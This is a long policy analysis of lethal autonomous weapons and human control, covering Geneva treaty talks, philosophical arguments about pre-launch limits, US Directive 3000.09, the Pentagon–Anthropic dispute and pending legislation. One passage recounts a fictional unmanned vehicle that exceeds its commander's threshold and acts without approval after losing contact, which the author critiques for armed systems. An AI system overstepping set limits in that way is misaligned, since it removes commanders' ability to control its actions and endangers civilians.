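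Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) cites Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, which named India and Israel, along with the United States and Russia, as the main opponents of negotiations. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, joined the September consensus but insisted that the text creates no new obligations and shouldn't become the basis for a treaty. It also said that the word "must" in the text binds each state only to duties it already has. China was less definite, supporting further rules and a mandate that everyone could accept.

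Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol. They and most other governments at the conference maintained that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Panama had argued in September that human control is also needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Austria feared that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and saw no point in another round of talks that didn't aim at a treaty.

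Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a treaty mandate and again asked for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase which no longer appeared in the drafts. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down" and said the delay puts civilians at risk, because armies are already using autonomous weapons and AI in targeting.

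Supporters of a treaty have a way around the consensus rule. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the coalition Stop Killer Robots, explains that any state can formally propose a new protocol, and that a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the convention's members, at least 65, agree. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. If two of them changed their minds, that majority would be lost, and some governments that want a treaty may not want one without the major military powers. A protocol would bind only the countries that joined it. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which other governments negotiated outside the convention after failing to get a ban within it.

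## Whether limits set before launch count as control

The drafts discussed in Geneva might allow an army to use a weapon that nobody can call back, if people first limited what it could attack, where and for how long. Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that such limits can be enough for meaningful human control.

Suppose a commander sends a drone with no radio into a valley for one hour to destroy any tank it finds there. The commander has chosen the kind of target, the place and the time, but the drone finds and attacks the individual tanks without help. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drone would count as autonomous, but Wood would say the commander can still control it.

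### Wood's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A person can control a process without watching it, by setting its limits in advance.
2. A commander can set such limits on a weapon.
3. If the commander understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do within those limits, its attacks carry out the commander's decision.
4. A weapon that nobody supervises can therefore be under meaningful human control.

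To support the first step, Wood describes an office thermostat that is set to 72°F and then runs the heating and cooling by itself. Wood also imagines a smarter one that senses how warm the person in the room feels and learns to allow for clothes and sunlight. Its owner still controls it, even though they can't follow everything it does and might be able to change the setting only early in the morning.

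A commander can limit a weapon through its payload and range. A drone carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. The commander also chooses where and when to use the weapon. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings it must never attack.

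Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. On this view, control requires people only in the policy loop. Wood calls the demand for direct control over every attack a ban in disguise, because it would also forbid missile defences that armies have used for decades.

The commander must be competent, though, and can't foresee what the weapon will do without knowing, for example, that it confuses bulldozers with tanks. A commander who knows this, takes precautions and accepts the remaining risk is still in control, even if the weapon hits a bulldozer. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and concludes only that a lack of control isn't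 a reason to reject all autonomous weapons, not that armies should use them.

### Extending a decision or handing it over

Wood calls a system "will-extending" when it helps its users do what they have decided to do, and "will-offloading" when its users let the machine's judgment replace their own. A prosthetic weapon, which carries out a decision its user has already made, is will-extending.

The main clue to how much a person decides is whether the person or the machine assesses the situation first. The drone's commander has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launch. An officer using a decision-support system often sees the machine's recommendation first, and it may influence all the officer's later thinking. Wood describes people who just defer to such recommendations as "meat-robots pressing buttons". A person can therefore make more of the decision when using an unsupervised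 drone than when using a program that can't fire weapons.

Wood accepts that good design and training can keep decision-support software from replacing its users' judgment. Conversely, careless use of a weapon can presumably replace its user's judgment. A commander who copies last week's limits onto a new valley without looking at the map, for example, has handed over much of the decision. The distinction therefore seems to describe how someone uses a machine rather than what kind of machine it is.

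Wood's view also has the awkward consequence that a system might count as will-extending once the people who approve its targets are removed. Wood considers the objection that senior officers who set the parameters of targeting software are doing the same thing as the drone's commander. Wood answers that the people who act on the software's recommendations decide only after seeing them. But that answer would no longer apply if an army removed those people and let the software attack directly within the senior officers' parameters, even if the attacks killed the same victims. Wood could reply that no senior officer could foresee the results of letting software attack across a whole city. That seems right, but it means that foresight matters more than whether a junior officer approves each target.

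### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set a stricter standard, drawing on philosophical work about free will. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
- **Tracing:** its actions must be traceable to someone who designs or uses it and has a proper moral understanding of what it does. As *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision software, explains, one such person is enough.

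A system can meet the tracking condition to varying degrees, according to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. A drone tracks one reason if it only checks whether an object is a tank, and two if it also checks for people nearby.

As Wood quotes them, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because such weapons can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adapt to morally important changes around them.

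Wood replies with the thermostat example again. The smart thermostat cools a meeting room because Wood is wearing a thick sweater, but the cold could make a colleague at the meeting ill. The thermostat has no information about this risk, but Wood still controls it and is to blame for forgetting about the colleague. International law doesn't require weapons to track reasons either, since it puts its duties on people. Wood even says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally.

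This account explains well whom to blame, but people also want control over weapons because it can prevent deaths, and blaming the commander afterwards doesn't do that. If firing blindly counts as meaningful control, the standard excludes very little. Wood's competence requirement is more useful because it rules out firing blindly, since the shooter can't foresee where the bullets will land.

### Three versions of the valley

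In the easiest version, the valley contains only enemy tanks and will stay that way for an hour. Wood's argument works well here because almost the only consideration the drone has to respond to is whether an object is an enemy tank, and the commander understands what the drone will do.

*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, gives a real example that comes close. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognized, and submarines rarely carry civilians.

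In the second version, refugees enter the valley on tractors and on foot twenty minutes after launch. The commander would call off the drone but can't. The drone might mistake a tractor for a tank, or attack a real tank as a family walks past. It fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the most important fact, the refugees' arrival. The tracing condition is harder to apply, since the commander understood both the drone and the valley as it was at launch.

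By Wood's standard, the commander should have considered who could arrive within the hour. People walking at 4 kilometres an hour could come from 4 kilometres away, and vehicles at 50 kilometres an hour from 50 kilometres away. If the drone searched for only ten minutes, those distances would fall to about 700 metres and 8 kilometres. One surveillance drone might be able to check 8 kilometres of road before launch, but checking every road within 50 kilometres would be much harder. Attacking at night protects farmers but could be worse for refugees who travel in the dark to avoid being seen.

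In the third version, a tank crew hears the drone, climbs out and surrenders. The crew is no longer a lawful target, though the tank still is. The crew might have about twenty seconds to surrender after the pilot of a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance loses the link, but they have an hour with the valley drone.

Heller argues that recognizing surrender mostly means recognizing objects and gestures. Under the law, surrender depends on what soldiers do, not on what they secretly intend, and the usual signs are few, such as raised hands or a white flag. A commander could therefore program the drone to break off its attack if it detected raised hands near a tank. This would be another limit set in advance, and it would make the drone track a reason it otherwise would not.

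But Wood's anti-tank weapon has no camera, so it would probably never notice the gesture. A camera might not be enough, because software has trouble recognizing human actions in bad weather, from unusual angles or in poor pictures, as Schwarz and Renic (2025) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Software may improve at this. An enemy could also exploit the rule by fixing a dummy with raised arms to every tank, although Heller points out that false surrenders have long fooled people too.

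The limits give the commander real control in the empty valley. If refugees or surrendering soldiers might appear, how much control the limits give depends on how long the drone searches, what its sensors can detect and what the commander knows about the surrounding area.

### Schwarz's objection

Wood treats the drone as a tool that carries out whatever its user has decided. The political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects this view in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. Schwarz argues that the weapons available to people shape what they think of doing and what seems justified to them. An AI weapon is part of a network of sensors, data and software, which determines what the weapon's users see and how quickly they see it. Schwarz argues that this limits users' thinking, knowledge and time, and so their ability to make moral decisions.

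One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to help crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster. The software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. An army engineer compared the software to an extra soldier in the tank. In Schwarz's view, the list influences the crew's judgment before anyone chooses from it.

The valley drone could affect its commander in a similar way. An officer without such drones might ask whether the tanks need attacking at all, or send scouts first, while an officer with forty drones in storage might start by asking which valleys to send them to. If the first twenty missions go well, the officer may spend less time checking the twenty-first valley.

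Schwarz's case is mostly theoretical, and the experiments on automation bias only partly support it, since some participants distrusted the software or took little notice of it. Older weapons also changed how officers thought. But the objection reveals a gap in Wood's argument. The commander's belief that the valley contains only tanks may come from targeting software, which may also have suggested the attack. The drone would then carry out the commander's order exactly, even though the commander had largely left the decision to that software. We can detect this problem with Wood's standard only if we apply it to everything the commander relied on, as well as to the drone.

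### Judgment at the moment of firing

Limits set in advance matter more if people often make bad decisions at the last moment, as Heller thinks they do. Heller describes a frightened new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a friend die, and meets fifteen-year-olds playing with realistic toy guns. In one experiment Heller cites, military cadets were more likely to mistake tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, experienced air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller also cites estimates that mistaken identity caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

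People who program and launch autonomous weapons, by contrast, decide "in the cooler moments before combat begins". Heller therefore wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People would establish beforehand that the target was lawful and that the weapon could do the job at least as well as soldiers, and after that they wouldn't need to supervise it.

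Schwarz and Renic answer that writing rules for a machine whose exact targets nobody can know may not involve enough human judgment to count as a decision to kill. They also accuse Heller of comparing real people with an ideal machine. One of Heller's accuracy figures, 94.78%, comes from a company's software for sorting photographs of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95%, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels.

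They are right that these figures are weak evidence about a battlefield. They go too far in calling the belief that autonomous weapons will one day do better than people "an article of faith", because armies can test the weapons and the software is improving. But Heller's point about cooler moments has a weakness, because calm planners can still rely on old information. The planners who approved the strike on the school in Minab were not under fire, and apparently relied on a record that was years out of date. The newest information is usually available just before the weapon fires.

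Heller could have used as an example the 2009 firefight in which Ray Ramos's platoon acted on mistaken reports and wounded two Rangers. The platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and already taken casualties. Smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge, and Ramos could hear the unease in the squad leaders' voices.

Ramos still thinks a person should make such decisions, because "AI computes; it does not judge." The firefight doesn't support this by itself, since a person judged and was wrong. A program given the same mistaken reports might also have fired. Ramos's argument depends on the claim that software would do worse where enemies hide among civilians. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. The valley resembles those places only when there are no refugees in it.

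A person can also be useful at the last moment without having the power to start an attack. Heller's exhausted recruit can kill the children because the recruit has a gun. Someone who can only stop the valley drone can't kill anyone by panicking that way. They could wrongly spare a tank that might later kill people, but they could also save the refugees, and seeing families on the road takes no unusual skill.

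Heller could reply that people who monitor machines often fail to step in, as the Patriot crews showed, and that commanders who count on these monitors might set looser limits. But if the limits stay the same, the power to stop the drone should prevent some wrongful attacks. That power seems worth keeping wherever civilians might arrive and a radio link can survive.

### Command in place of control

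When a weapon cannot maintain a communications link with its operator, some researchers prefer to speak of command rather than control. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in a 2023 chapter of the same name, which proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before using an autonomous weapon. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

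A commander would first rehearse with the weapon in simulations, which would be slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones. The directive would then state which missions the weapon could carry out, in what terrain and weather, what risks were acceptable, and who was responsible for what. For the valley drone, this process could make someone decide in advance what it should do about refugees and surrendering crews.

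Devitt admits that medical directives often fail, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens, but replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it can't revise the agreement. The restriction may help, but a machine that can't revise the agreement will carry on when the refugees arrive.

In a 2026 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass propose giving the machine more freedom. Their approach builds on mission command, in which officers explain what they want to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, and that shared understanding and initiative apply only in some circumstances.

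In the chapter's fictional example, a commander orders an unmanned vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the chapter presents this as a success.

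It is a sensible choice for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the soldier. An armed drone with the same freedom might follow tanks out of the valley and into a village because its commander wanted them destroyed. Wood's argument depends on the drone staying within its limits, but this kind of command lets the drone exceed them when doing so seems to serve the commander's purpose. Human subordinates have similar freedom, but they can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish them for what they do. If a weapon reaches one of its limits and can't contact anyone, the safer instruction is to stop attacking.

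## United States rules on human judgment in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. In that case, a drone that had lost contact would have to break off because it couldn't get that input.

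The department first issued the directive in 2012 and published a new version in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another rewrite. The directive contains no promise that a person will approve every attack, though people often say it does.

### What the directive requires

Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a rule for designers, so a weapon can meet it if its commander is able to use judgment, even if the commander doesn't do so on a particular day. A separate rule requires people who authorize or operate weapons to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

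The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Service explains that human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

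The rules on testing are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and look for unexpected behaviour. If they later change the software, they must check that the safety features still work. Under the directive's glossary, the risk of unintended attacks must be acceptable and still let the weapon do its job. The directive doesn't require the lowest possible risk, because only a weapon that never fired would meet that standard.

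The controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand, including which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A clear warning that the order "ready" would make a Patriot fire might have saved Lieutenant White's life in 2003.

The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably wouldn't apply to a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to the target. Its exclusion of software that isn't a weapon system is a much larger gap. A program like Maven can recommend a target, but the directive's rules on testing and controls don't clearly apply to it.

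### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

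These officials check the weapon's design, testing and legal review, and whether it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They approve a type of weapon, so soldiers could use it in hundreds of attacks without asking again. A substantial change to its software, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review. For example, if the officials approved a drone for attacking tanks in a desert, the army would need another approval before sending it to look for trucks in a town.

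Several kinds of weapon can skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

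A Patriot battery that fires automatically at missiles seems to fit the second exemption. In 2003, Patriot mistook two crewed aircraft for missiles, so the safety of the exemption depends on how well the system recognizes missiles. The rules on testing, training and controls still apply to exempt weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need", but the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply. Officials could easily call the need urgent whenever an enemy was already using autonomous weapons, so the waiver might matter most in a war where commanders wanted such weapons.

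The Pentagon must notify Congress of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public has had less information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review.

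### Why "a person in the loop" is the wrong description

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's policy rules don't contain that phrase or an equivalent requirement. The Pentagon has a procedure for approving weapons that select targets themselves, which it wouldn't need if a person had to select every target.

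Senior officials could approve even the drone that hunts tanks in a valley and has no radio, if they thought its tests, design and limits were good enough. Nobody would then have to approve each attack.

The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon. By that standard, Russia's V2U also has a person in the loop, even if it flies without a modem and finds its own targets.

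According to Just Security, the directive does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and there were no known reports that the United States had deployed one. This may be right about what American forces do, but it seems too strong as a reading of the directive. The text describes how to get such a weapon approved, so the Pentagon could start using one without changing the rules.

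### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The rules came under pressure in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on turning the armed forces into an "AI-first" fighting force. An order that month also required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The order implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

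The Pentagon wanted to change its contract with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. It argued that a supplier shouldn't forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic insisted on keeping both safeguards.

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. The Pentagon could reasonably say that its reviewers are better placed than a software company to judge a weapon, and that they answer to an elected government. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, so that it doesn't depend on "CEO-level decisions". Anthropic could reply that a contract gives firmer protection than a directive, because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite a directive.

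The dispute reached the courts within weeks. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February. It also reports that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. On 8 April, it says, a federal appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's emergency request for a stay, which would have put a decision on hold. Neither ruling settled who was right about autonomous weapons, and it isn't clear where the litigation stands now.

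Even if Anthropic had kept its safeguards, they would still have allowed many military uses of AI. For example, Claude could have helped officers prepare target lists in Iran, because people approved the strikes.

### The June memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

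It does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. On a strict reading, this would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch. The Pentagon might instead argue that limits set beforehand are enough, or that a commander can correct the next mission.

The memorandum also made the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute wider government policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system their personnel depend on. The memorandum orders an end to contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the order somewhat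 more broadly, as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

There is good reason to stop a supplier from switching off software during a battle. A limit that the supplier and the military accept before signing a contract is less dangerous, because commanders can plan around it. But the ban on letting companies "prevent use" of a system could cover both shutdowns and agreed limits.

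A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid rewrite posed to American troops and allies. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new rules shortened testing, sped up deployment or limited commanders' judgment. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the experiment on identifying aircraft and worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces would want reliable weapons anyway, but he also thought Congress should put the central role of people into law.

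Later in June, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how staffs choose and strike targets. The Russian state agency Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of the Western reporting, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), describes a possible move from the current rules, under which people start actions, to systems in which AI starts them under human control. According to the summary, the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might force American forces to use fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from years of study.

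The change could let software start preparing an attack before an officer has decided to make one. Today an officer might decide to attack a missile launcher and ask software to find a suitable aircraft. Under the possible future arrangement, the software might find the launcher, assign the aircraft and begin preparing the strike, while the officer watched and could cancel it. If the officer did nothing, the attack might go ahead. The summary doesn't establish that the doctrine would allow this, and "human control" could still require an officer to approve the strike.

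### The deadline for a revised directive

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no text of a new version has appeared in later accounts of the Pentagon's plans for autonomy. The January 2023 version therefore remains the best guide to what American policy requires.

Congress should find out about any revision before the public does. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change to the directive and explain it. If the Pentagon had issued the update on the last permitted day, the committees should have heard by 3 October.

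The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganizing the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo that calls for a new command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The command is supposed to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the Pentagon wants for the command.

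### What the defence bill would make law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the 2023 directive's human-judgment standard and review process into law, making them harder to change. The draft largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. But it adds conditions that the directive lacks or leaves vague.

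Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

A weapon without a communications link may be unable to meet some of these requirements. Nobody can supervise the valley drone after launch, so the bill could forbid it. That would depend on the final wording, since a self-destruct timer might count as a way to end an attack but wouldn't let anyone take manual control.

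The records could be just as useful. The Minab strike would have been easier to investigate if a system had stored where each recommendation came from and when someone last checked it. Reports of near misses could also reveal a recurring mistake before it killed anyone. Without them, the Pentagon learns mostly from attacks whose mistakes become public.

NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This seems to cover software like Maven, although the bill still doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate. It lists the controls a person must have but apparently doesn't specify how much time or information they need.

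The draft would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that covered systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, and its provisions could still change.

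### Three proposals for stricter rules

CSIS wants the revised directive to define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether a drone or the software that commands a group of drones. CSIS argues that the June memorandum already treats AI as a set of connected layers and requires the software to be controllable, so a definition that covers only the drone would leave out the layer where the decision to strike is made.

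The proposal would close a gap if software began ordering strikes by itself. Like the Geneva definition, it might not cover Maven as people now use it, because an officer approves each target. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a death. That would include Maven, but perhaps also a program that plans fuel deliveries to bombers.

As a middle course, the Pentagon could apply its rules for semi-autonomous weapons to software that recommends specific targets. It would have to test how often the software repeated errors from an old database, and the screen would have to make the software's limits clear to trained users. The software wouldn't need approval from three senior officials every time its makers improved it. If the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with another company's model, staff would still have to test the new model because it might make different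 mistakes.

*Hands on the Trigger* proposes a minimum review time for each target, which would prevent twenty-second approvals. Software could enforce it by keeping the "Approve" button inactive until the time had passed. Early in the Iran war, American forces struck an average of 342 targets a day. With a ten-minute minimum, reviewing that many would take 57 hours of work a day, or five people on 12-hour shifts. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take about 833 hours, or 70 people.

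That seems practical for buildings and other fixed targets. There would need to be exceptions for incoming missiles and for launchers about to drive away, and commanders in a hurry might apply those exceptions too broadly.

A minimum review time also doesn't ensure that reviewers check the AI's recommendation. The Cove describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorize a strike that an ally's AI has recommended, and a legal officer with thirty seconds to advise. It suggests a script of five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". A minimum time would help more if reviewers also had to answer a question like that, because they would have to look for new evidence.

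In a law journal article, DiNapoli questions how people use the term "the loop" and proposes that the United States adopt meaningful human control as its standard. That standard could shift attention from what a weapon's design allows to what its users understand and can do in an actual attack.

But without a definition, the phrase has the same weakness as "appropriate". Wood thinks a commander can have meaningful control over a drone that nobody supervises, while many campaigners want a person to control each attack. If Congress adopted the phrase without choosing between these views, the Pentagon could use the new term and keep most of its current practice. The proposal would work better if it listed what a user must know, how much time they must have and when they must be able to stop an attack.

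### The case for a flexible standard

The United States has argued for years, including at talks in Geneva, against a fixed rule on human control of weapons. Its best argument is that weapons differ too much for one rule to suit them all. A rule strict enough for a drone over a crowded town might prevent a warship from shooting down a missile in time.

Flexibility also helps rules stay useful as technology changes. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be outdated within six months. An American paper from 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that automatic functions can make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is right, a law that always required a person to do the aiming could lead to more deaths.

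These are good reasons not to set one level of human judgment for every weapon, but they don't justify leaving the level unstated for each one. The officials who review an autonomous weapon must already decide whether its users can exercise enough judgment. They could also record who has to decide what, with which information and in how much time, and give the record to Congress. The standard would stay flexible, but an investigator could tell whether a unit had broken it.

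Britain's wording is a little more demanding, although its plans also emphasize speed. According to The Cove, one British policy document calls for "appropriate human oversight" and another for "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". POST, the British Parliament's research office, describes the planned Digital Targeting Web as decision support for human operators. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) gives the aim as understanding, deciding and acting faster than adversaries. The ministry planned to deliver the first parts in 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* (2026), and Janes reports that at least £17 billion will go to the web and its underlying data network between 2030 and 2035. In January the ministry named 26 companies to develop decision-support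 tools for its Asgard targeting program. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* expect faster targeting to kill more civilians. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to show that its human oversight works.

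## Why full autonomy is hard to bring into an army

Senior Pentagon officials can approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, but somebody still has to build one that works, buy enough of them and teach soldiers to use them. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, groups the obstacles into eight barriers. The table gives an example of each and how Steckler expects a major war to affect it.

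| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best software needs | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test | Resistance gives way once its cost becomes clear |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for one drone | Procedures get much faster |
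| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Most opposition disappears |
| Industry | Limits on Chinese parts make American drones expensive | Output rises, but high wages and missing parts remain |
| Testing | The Navy cleared an unmanned helicopter for use six years after its first flight | Tests get shorter, but weapons must still be safe enough to use |
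| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Still slow, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals get faster, but commanders keep their authority |

The last barrier is human approval. A drone that needs a commander's permission has to wait for it, which slows the attack. Steckler counts this as a constraint but wants armies to keep human approval for decisions such as how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

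### What small drones still can't do

Steckler calls a drone autonomous if it can navigate, make decisions and carry out complex operations without human control. The definition in the Pentagon's directive is easier to meet, because a weapon only has to select and engage targets by itself. A drone could therefore meet it and still be bad at most of what Steckler describes.

A small drone can carry only limited computing power, because the computer and its battery take up weight that could otherwise go to explosives and fuel or flight batteries. According to Steckler, the best object-detection programs that fit on such devices perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Programs that can reason about a scene are too slow. If one took four seconds to interpret a picture, a drone flying at 25 metres a second would travel 100 metres in that time.

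Recognizing a tank is also easier than knowing whether it still works. Suppose a field contains 10 working tanks and 90 wrecks, and the software judges each one correctly 90% of the time. It will target nine working tanks and nine wrecks, so half the drones will attack wrecks. That only wastes drones, but the same error rate in telling fighters from civilians would kill civilians.

AI has advanced very quickly in 2026, but the most capable models run in data centres, which a jammed drone can't contact. Engineers can still use these models to train smaller ones. Limited onboard computing is mainly a problem for the small, cheap drones that armies want to buy in huge numbers, since larger aircraft have room for better computers and more sensors. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for the YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet that Anduril is building to fly alongside crewed fighters.

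The second technical limit is a lack of training data. The self-driving car company Waymo has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where it operates, and it still uses remote staff to help its cars through difficult situations. No army has comparable data for a country it has never fought in. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that the ships are still worse than people at spotting whales and dolphins because there are too few pictures to train on.

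The American military also makes poor use of the data it has. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that its data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. Newer AI is good at labelling pictures, so the lack of labels may already matter less, but AI can't label footage that the military hasn't collected. Russia and Ukraine record new battlefield footage every day, and CSIS warns that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

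More data can also cause new mistakes. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, where software trained on crashes learned to swerve so violently that the cars crashed more often.

The third limit is deception. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit the weaknesses of enemy algorithms.

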